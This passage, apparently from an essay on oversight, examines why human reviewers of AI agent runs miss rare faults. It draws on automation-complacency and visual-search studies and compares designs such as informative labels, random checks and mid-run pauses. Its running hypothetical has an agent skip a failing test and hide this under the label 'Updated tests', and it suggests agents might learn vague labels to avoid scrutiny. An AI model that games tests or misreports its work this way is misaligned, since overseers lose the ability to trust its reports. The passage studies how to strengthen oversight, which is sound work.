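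One of the six problems resembles the decision to expand a step. Students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly better on average, just as half a minute of checking can be better than a small risk of an hour's repair. Among the students who read the probabilities, 64 percent chose the certain loss, compared with only 28 percent of those who had learned by pressing buttons.

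The two groups differed in the same direction on all six problems, and the difference was statistically significant on five. One reason was that students pressed the buttons a median of only 15 times per problem. On average, 78 percent of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw that loss less often than expected chose to risk it, compared with 6 of the other 13. Students also gave more weight to what they had seen recently. The second half of a student's presses predicted 75 percent of final choices, and the first half only 59 percent.

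Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected in 2006 that sampling error could explain the result, since a student who never sees a large loss has no reason to fear it. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events even beyond this error. Sampling error alone would be a problem for reviewers, who can easily open 50 steps without finding a fault. The dispute matters more for the remedy, because telling reviewers the agent's true fault rate would correct a sampling error but might not be enough if they also underweight faults they know about.

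The students could sample for free and saw the result of every press. A reviewer spends time on each expansion and may overlook a fault, so reviewers will probably collect less evidence than the students did, and that evidence will make the agent look better than it is.

In *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures* (Aharonov‐Majar, Rajivan and colleagues, 2020), participants ran a simulated computer system for 20 periods of ten trials each. They could pay for an update, at a fixed price of 10 points in one version, to remove the risk of a security failure that would lose them 100. Participants who knew that automatic updates existed made fewer updates by hand, but this difference disappeared with experience. If reviewers behave similarly, a warning that the agent makes mistakes will influence them less as they gain experience of their own.

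### Missing rare targets in full view

Rarity also makes people worse at finding things when they do look. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When half of the displays contained a tool, people missed 7 percent of the tools. When only 1 percent contained one, they missed 30 percent and decided much faster that a display had no tool.

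This lowers q, the expansion rule's term for the chance that a reviewer notices a fault after opening the step. At a fault rate of 1 percent, a reviewer who notices 93 percent of faults saves an expected 33 seconds by opening a step, slightly more than the 30 seconds it takes. A reviewer who notices 70 percent saves only 25 seconds. Nobody knows whether reviewers of agent runs lose this much accuracy, but any loss further reduces the benefit of opening steps, which is already low when faults are scarce.

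Haste seems to cause some of the misses. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people responded faster when targets were rare, but often caught their mistakes if they could correct their last response. But a later paper, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, reports that trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers also miss rare targets, and that most attempts to reduce the problem have had little success. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and other researchers tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and making them respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, but the bursts also caused more false alarms.

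*No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* describes another explanation, in which people raise their standard of evidence when targets are rare. They then notice only the most obvious or typical examples and may miss others while looking straight at them. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 percent of trials, and they attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention. Both could easily affect a reviewer, who might notice a deleted test file but miss the one added word that causes a test to be skipped.

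How likely people are to find a target depends on how rare that type of target is, as well as on how often targets appear overall. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied performance across millions of searches. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players searching for 78 kinds of illegal item in a game found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see.

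An agent's faults come in many types, so each type is much rarer than faults in general. If 1 percent of steps contained a fault, and the faults were divided equally among 20 types, each type would appear in one of every 2,000 steps. A reviewer could become good at spotting the mistakes an agent often makes and still miss an unusual one.

Higher stakes may help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when rewards were unequal. But when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency affected detection more.

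Screening for disease is probably closer to reviewing than these laboratory tasks are. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that only three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America are likely to have it, and that the image stays in view until the radiologist moves on. An opened step also stays in view, and a reviewer can reason about its text as well as scan it. But unlike a radiologist, who has been trained to recognize what they are looking for, a reviewer may not know what form a fault will take.

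### Operators who had to open hidden readings

The closest laboratory parallel to expanding a label comes from AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid usually raised an alarm and gave a diagnosis. The operator could order the repair at once or first check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs. The display hid each of these readings until the operator clicked on it, then hid it again after ten seconds, so researchers could record exactly which readings each operator had opened.

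Elin Bahner, Anke Hüper and Dietrich Manzey used the simulation in an experiment published in 2008. Some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could fail. Manzey and colleagues report that 21 percent of participants later followed a wrong diagnosis. People who had seen the aid fail in training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, and only a minority of those who opened all the necessary readings followed the wrong diagnosis.

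A companion experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had a much worse result. Its 23 engineering students practiced finding faults by hand for one session before they used the aid. All heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it, but its diagnoses were always correct in training. They then worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults, the last of which the aid misdiagnosed.

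On average, students opened 60 percent of the readings relevant to each of the first nine diagnoses. When the wrong diagnosis came, 74 percent of students followed it, and about four-fifths of those had not opened all the readings they needed. Students who caught the error had opened 89 percent of the relevant readings for the first nine diagnoses, compared with 49 percent for those who missed it.

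Half of the students had experienced a different kind of failure in training, in which the aid raised no alarm when something broke. This made them more watchful for such silent faults. They opened about 19 readings a minute when all seemed well, compared with 14 for the other students, and only 18 percent of them missed the first silent fault, compared with 80 percent of the others. But they were no better at checking diagnoses. In the earlier experiment, wrong diagnoses in training had made participants better at checking diagnoses but not at noticing silent faults.

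People seem to learn to distrust the part of a system that failed, rather than the whole system. A reviewer who expands "Cleaned up" and finds that the agent deleted a needed file may expand that label more often afterward but still never expand "Updated tests".

### How long the lesson lasts

Manzey and colleagues tested 88 engineering students to see how long the effect of a failure lasts. For half of them, a diagnostic aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave every student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Of the students who had seen the early failure, 2 of 44 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of 44 who had not seen it.

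In the longer sessions, students who had experienced the early failure opened 97 percent of the readings they needed to check each correct diagnosis, compared with 92 percent for the others, and this gap lasted the whole session. Their trust in the aid gradually recovered as it gave correct diagnoses, but they kept checking. The effect seems to have lasted much longer than the brief increase in care that a visible failure may have caused among programmers. The students were doing the same kind of check each time, which may have made the lesson easier to apply.

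Students who saw more correct diagnoses first were no more likely to follow the wrong one. Six of 44 followed it after 5 correct diagnoses, and 5 of 44 after 20. They also did not open significantly fewer of the necessary readings over time. This is evidence against the idea that every correct result makes people check less. But the sessions lasted a few hours at most, and a reviewer's habits may develop over months.

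*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that Manzey co-wrote, reaches more pessimistic conclusions about training: practice doesn't cure complacency, training and instructions can't prevent people from relying too much on decision aids, and experts are affected as well as beginners. The two results are compatible if meeting a failure makes errors less common without eliminating them.

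All these operators had advantages over a reviewer of agent runs. They usually had an alarm to alert them to a problem, and they had learned which two to four readings were enough for most diagnoses. A reviewer with eight labels and no alarm has to decide where to look and what would count as evidence, so reviewers are unlikely to check at the high rates found in some of these experiments.

### Opening everything and still missing the error

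In another experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 42 students used one of three versions of the aid and 14 worked without it. On average, those with an aid opened 93.5 percent of the readings they needed, but 18 of the 42 still followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

Eleven of those 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading once the readings contradicted the diagnosis, while those who missed it moved on at their normal pace.

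In the experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation immediately after the final diagnosis and asked the 88 students what they had seen. Eleven had followed the wrong diagnosis, five of them after opening everything needed to check it. Only one of those five could report the contradictory evidence. Three others said the nitrogen flow had been standard, as the diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis couldn't recall all the readings they had checked.

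These students still opened the readings but no longer paid much attention to them, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". A reviewer could likewise open "Updated tests" every time, glance at the changed lines and close it, and an expansion rate would count this as a check.

### Complacency or correct sampling

Researchers often call this kind of reduced checking complacency. The psychologist Neville Moray objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone watching several things has to divide their time and should look least often at whatever rarely fails, so they will miss some failures even if they divide their time perfectly. Moray therefore argued for comparing how often people look with how often they should, and calling them complacent only when they look too little.

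The AutoCAMS experiments are partly consistent with this advice. They compare the readings people opened with the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, but they don't establish whether a complete check was worth the effort. In the companion experiment, the students who opened 60 percent of the relevant readings had two other tasks to do and had never seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis, so leaving some readings closed may have been a good use of their time. In the later experiment with three versions of the aid, the students also economized sensibly, since they gradually stopped opening readings that were merely useful but still opened nearly all the necessary ones.

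Looking without taking in the information is harder to defend as good sampling, because these students spent time on the check and got almost nothing from it. But paying attention also takes effort, and a person who expects to find nothing may save that effort for something else. Still, the researchers had explicitly warned participants to check every diagnosis, so the students were not free to decide that checking was unnecessary.

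To tell complacency from correct sampling in reviews of agent runs, researchers would need to know how often steps with each kind of label contain a fault. Experts could estimate this by examining a random sample of steps, including ones that reviewers left closed. Researchers would also need to measure how long a check takes, how often it succeeds and how much harm a missed fault does, and to ask reviewers how common they think faults are. The table applies the break-even rate of 1.2 percent from the invented example to three reviewers who open nothing.

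| Actual fault rate | Reviewer's estimate | Why the reviewer opens nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 0.7% | Checking isn't worth the time |
| 2% | 0.7% | The reviewer's experience has misled them |
| 2% | 2% | The reviewer is complacent |

Click records would be identical for all three reviewers. The second needs better information, while the third already has it but doesn't act on it. Many reviewers may be like the second, since 50 or more expansions often reveal no fault.

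Researchers could also change one of these quantities and test whether reviewers respond as the expansion rule predicts. The students with the three versions of the aid opened 97.6 percent of what they needed for the simplest checks and 91.1 percent for the most complex, so they responded to effort. But this doesn't show that they responded by the right amount, and a complacent person might also skip the hardest checks.

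Even the first reviewer in the table may be checking far less than other people need. The ten-hour loss in the earlier example falls mostly on other people, and counting all of it puts the break-even rate at only about 0.12 percent.

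## Ways to get the right steps expanded

Under the expansion rule, a reviewer should open a step when p × q × L exceeds c. A designer can give reviewers a better estimate of p, make checks quicker, help them notice more in the steps they open, or let them check early enough to prevent more of the loss. A team can also ignore the rule and open some steps regardless of their labels.

### Labels that separate faulty steps from sound ones

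The details most likely to make a label diagnostic are the object the agent acted on, the result, and any departure from the instruction. The table shows the payments labels rewritten to include these details, using invented file and test names.

| Original label | Rewritten label |
|---|---|
| Read 14 files | Read 14 files in billing/invoices |
| Found the rounding error | Found the rounding error: totals rounded before tax (payments.py) |
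| Edited the payment module | Changed 6 lines in payments.py |
| Ran the tests | Ran 212 tests: 211 passed, 1 failed (refund_total) |
| Updated tests | Skipped failing test refund_total; not part of the request |
| Ran the tests again | Ran 212 tests: 211 passed, 0 failed, 1 skipped |
| Cleaned up | Deleted 2 temporary files made during this run |
| Committed the changes | Committed 2 files: payments.py, test_refunds.py |

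The longest new label has 65 characters, so each fits on one line of an ordinary terminal. A reviewer who wanted only a cause, a change and a round of tests could stop at the original fourth label. The new fourth label mentions a failure, so the same reviewer has to read the next two labels to see what became of it, and might even reject the run without opening anything.

The software can fill in most of the new label details from its own record, including file names and test counts. This helps answer the main objection to better labels, which is that their writer is still fallible. The agent that skipped the test may also label the fifth step, and it could write "Updated tests" as before. Even then, the reviewer would see one failed test before that step and one skipped test after it.

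A model still has to judge what counts as a departure from the instruction, and it can easily overuse the warning "not part of the request". Suppose the warning appears on 60 percent of faulty steps and 30 percent of sound ones. Its diagnosticity is 2, and with the earlier invented numbers, opening a step with the warning saves an expected 50 seconds. If a cautious agent adds the warning to 55 percent of sound steps, the saving falls to about 27 seconds, less than the 30 seconds it takes to look. An agent trained to win approval might also learn to use vague labels because they attract fewer questions.

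The experiments on better cues involved people exploring data or searching the web. In *Scented Widgets*, Willett, Heer and Agrawala (2007) added small bar charts to the sliders and buttons of a program for exploring US employment since 1850. The bars showed how many earlier users had visited or commented on each view. Twenty-eight students spent 15 minutes looking for evidence for or against each of three claims, such as that technology makes occupations obsolete. The researchers counted relevant comments on views that nobody had commented on before.

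Across all the tasks, the bars made no significant difference (p = 0.54). They helped only in each student's first task, and only after the researchers excluded a claim that few views were relevant to. In those trials, students made an average of 4.1 discoveries with visit counts, 3.6 with comment counts and 1.9 with plain controls. That comparison included only about six people per condition. Even so, 24 of the 28 students ranked the plain controls last.

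Willett and colleagues suggest that people rely on such cues until they know the data. That could make the cues most useful to a reviewer who is new to a project, although each new run contains something unfamiliar even to an experienced one. Willett and colleagues also warn that too many cues clutter a display, and that people favor a control that stands out from its neighbors. A red mark on one step could therefore draw attention away from a fault in another.

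Longer labels can also do harm. *What are you looking for?* (Cutrell and Guan, 2007) used eye tracking to study the effect of showing more text from each page in search results. The extra text significantly improved performance when people were looking for information, but worsened it when they wanted to reach a particular website. It may have drawn their attention away from the web address, which is the best clue to whose site it is. Explanation in a long label could similarly distract a reviewer from the name of a deleted file, so the object and the result should come first.

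### Making a step quicker to check

Faster checks can help even when the labels are useless. If a better display cut the time to check each step in the payments example from 30 seconds to 10, any step with more than a 0.4 percent chance of a fault would be worth opening. At the assumed rate of 1 percent, the reviewer should open all eight steps, which would take 80 seconds per run and catch 70 percent of faults.

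Vasconcelos and colleagues tested how much easier a check has to be before people use it. In one of their maze studies, 340 people chose among four exits with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Half saw only the exit the AI suggested, and the others also saw its path drawn on the maze. In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, seeing the path made no notable difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which took far more effort to solve unaided, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits.

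In further studies that varied the explanation, written directions such as "left, up, right" took more effort to check than a drawn path, because people had to trace them through the maze themselves. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was easier to use. An agent's paragraph about why it changed a test is like the written directions because the reviewer still has to find the lines it describes. Showing the changed line beside the test's failure message would be closer to the drawn path.

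Whenever the simulated AI in these explanations was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could find the error. But a real agent can give a clear and convincing explanation that omits its mistake. In Magentic-UI, displaying requirements and assumptions seemed to raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. A display should therefore help reviewers check the record itself rather than follow the agent's argument.

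*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that separates an agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results, and adds a timeline and file previews. Eight people answered questions about two long runs, one with AgentGUI and one with the agent's ordinary dashboard. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, or 38 percent less time (p = 0.023). The largest savings were on questions about the files the agent had produced and how it had spent its time.

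Accuracy was also higher, at 93 percent compared with 80, though one participant's score of 50 percent with the dashboard accounts for part of the gap. But the participants were looking up facts, and they were given both what to find and where to look. The study supports a lower c for someone who already has a suspicion, but it doesn't show that people find more faults.

AgentGUI can also hand part of the inspection to another model, which divides the task into criteria and looks for evidence that the agent met each one. In a trial with an agent producing 15 files from a patient's records, one such audit raised the completion rate from 44 to 78 percent for a small model and from 92 to 98 percent for a larger one. The scoring program checked only that the files existed. Such an auditor might catch a missing report but still pass a payments program with a skipped test.

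Deciding whether to open a step takes effort, in addition to the effort of opening it. The developer of Trip, a search engine for medical evidence, once considered hiding the text under each result until the user pointed at it. He asked researchers who had used eye tracking to study web search, and they replied that in their earlier work, the mental effort of deciding to look usually outweighed the benefit of fitting more results on the page. Trip Database's *snippets in trip 2* (2007) quotes the reply, which gives no figures. If the same is true of agent runs, a display should show some details from the start, such as any line that disables a test. The skipped test would take up no more room than the label that hides it. In a run with hundreds of steps, though, the software would have to select which details to show, and it could select the wrong ones.

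### Making reviewers think before they accept

An opened step is useful only if the reviewer takes in what it shows, so some designs aim to raise q. Doctors use checklists and enforced pauses, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, to interrupt quick judgments. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such measures on 199 people who picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photograph of a meal and chose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI recognized the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

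Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first. The table shows how often people in each group picked the right ingredient, and how often they followed a wrong suggestion.

| Condition | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient, AI wrong | Followed AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
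| No AI | 42% | 49% | Not applicable |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing people to think recovered less than half of the accuracy they lost when the AI was wrong. It made no real difference to accuracy over all the questions, so people presumably rejected more of the good suggestions. They rated the forcing designs as more complex. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only people who enjoy mental effort improved significantly when the AI was wrong, from 2 to 11 percent.

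In the version that made people click, Buçinca and colleagues showed the meal and hid the AI's answer, so people saw the evidence before the conclusion. A collapsed summary also makes people click, but it shows the agent's account and hides the evidence. A display that copied the experiment would show the changes to the payments program first and hide the agent's labels and final message until the reviewer had recorded a verdict.

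A simpler rule would be to block approval until the reviewer has opened every step, but opening steps can become a reflex. Suppose reviewers glance at each step for five seconds and notice only 10 percent of faults. They would spend 40 seconds per run to save an expected 29 seconds, which is worse than opening nothing, even though the click log would show an expansion rate of 100 percent. In the life-support simulation, some students opened every necessary reading and still followed a wrong diagnosis, which shows that this risk is real. The experiment on meals took about 15 minutes, which is too short to show whether forcing loses its effect once people get used to it.

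Interruptions may stay effective longer if they are fewer and better chosen, like the checkpoints in Zhou and colleagues' system. Training that exposes reviewers to real failures could also help them take required checks seriously.

### Opening steps at random

Before the reviewer can accept a run, the software opens one step at random and asks the reviewer whether it is sound, so the choice doesn't depend on the step's label or the reviewer's suspicions. In the payments run, it has a one in eight chance of choosing "Updated tests". The reviewer notices 70 percent of faults in opened steps, so this check has about a 9 percent chance of catching the skipped test under that label.

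The table compares this policy with others over 1,000 eight-step runs. It uses the same invented numbers as before, so 80 steps contain a fault and each missed fault leads to an hour of lost time. The label in the third and fourth rows has a diagnosticity of 5.

| Steps opened in each run | Faults caught, out of 80 | Hours spent checking | Hours lost to missed faults | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
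| None | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| One at random | 7 | 8 | 73 | 81 |
| Those with the label | 28 | 7 | 52 | 59 |
| Those with the label, and one other at random | 32 | 15 | 48 | 63 |
| All, at 10 seconds each | 56 | 22 | 24 | 46 |

Opening one random step per run is a poor way to catch faults. It takes slightly more time than it saves, and an informative label catches four times as many faults with less effort. The case for random checks depends on what the reviewer learns from them. They keep providing evidence even after a long series of sound steps, including evidence about labels that nobody would choose to open.

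Random checks produce evidence slowly. If 1,000 checks turned up seven faults, the true fault rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1 percent, which includes the break-even rate of 1.2 percent. But if the agent's fault rate were 3 percent, the same number of checks would turn up about 21 faults, enough to show that steps were worth opening. One reviewer might need years to collect 1,000 checks, but a team that pooled its results could do so in weeks.

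Random checks also can't separate p from q, because seven discoveries could mean that faults are rare or that reviewers miss most of them. A team could measure q by planting known faults in some of the selected steps, but it would have to remove them before anyone used the work. Planted faults might also keep reviewers more alert, but lead them to raise more false alarms.

The policy looks much better if a missed fault wastes ten hours across an organization. Missing all seven faults would then waste 70 hours, while finding them takes about eight. But the reviewer loses only one of those ten hours, so the organization would have to require the check. There is then the same risk that people click through it without reading, though one check per run is easier to take seriously than eight.

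### Reviewing during the run

The expansion rule leaves out the time a reviewer spends getting work redone after finding a fault at the end of a run. If this took 20 minutes, finding a fault would save 40 minutes instead of an hour, and the expected gain from opening a step in the payments example would fall from 25 seconds to 17. If the reviewer caught the fault during the run and corrected it in a minute, before the agent built on it, the gain would return to almost 25 seconds.

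*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel that pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. It groups smaller operations together. At each pause, it explains the change and shows the formula and the cells involved. When one formula fills 500 cells, checking the formula is much quicker than checking every cell. The user can ask a question, correct the step or try an alternative before the agent continues.

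In the payments run, an agent with this rule would have stopped when it decided to skip the failing test, so the reviewer would not have needed to pick that step from a list of eight.

Sixteen people used PISTA for one spreadsheet task and an ordinary agent for another. The ordinary agent made all its changes at once and then summarized them.

| Measure | PISTA | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of subtasks completed | 53% | 50% |
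| Issues found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

People explained the agent's work in significantly more detail after using PISTA (p = 0.015) and said they understood its changes better, but they completed about the same share of the work. Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for the difference in issues found, and the count includes issues that PISTA itself pointed out. They conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as an agent makes them. The experiment supports this much better for understanding than for catching faults.

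Users may not look closely even when the agent pauses. Only 6 of the 16 participants used the feature that showed the underlying formulas. One said that because they trusted PISTA more, they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Being less thorough could be reasonable if the pauses had already exposed the agent's mistakes, but the similar completion rates give little sign that the finished work was better. If pauses are frequent, users may also start approving them routinely, as some practitioners already do with permission requests.

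The biggest drawback is that someone has to be present while the agent works. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents every day. Ten often watched an agent to catch errors, and one of them had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But most found the record of the agent's work hard to follow, and many felt that watching wasted their time. Eleven said they switched to other work while they waited.

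The researchers then built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat that lists decisions the agent has made without instructions from the user. A skipped test could appear there for review without the agent having to stop. In a study with 16 people, participants spent 13 percent of their waiting time away from the agent's tab with Sidecar and 35 percent without it. Some noticed choices they had forgotten to specify and would otherwise have discovered only in the finished work.

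Sidecar also increased people's mental workload, partly because they had to work out how its suggestions related to what the agent was doing. The waits in the study typically lasted just over a minute. When an agent works overnight, a panel or a pause helps only if someone is awake to respond, and an agent that stops at its first doubtful decision may have done very little by morning.
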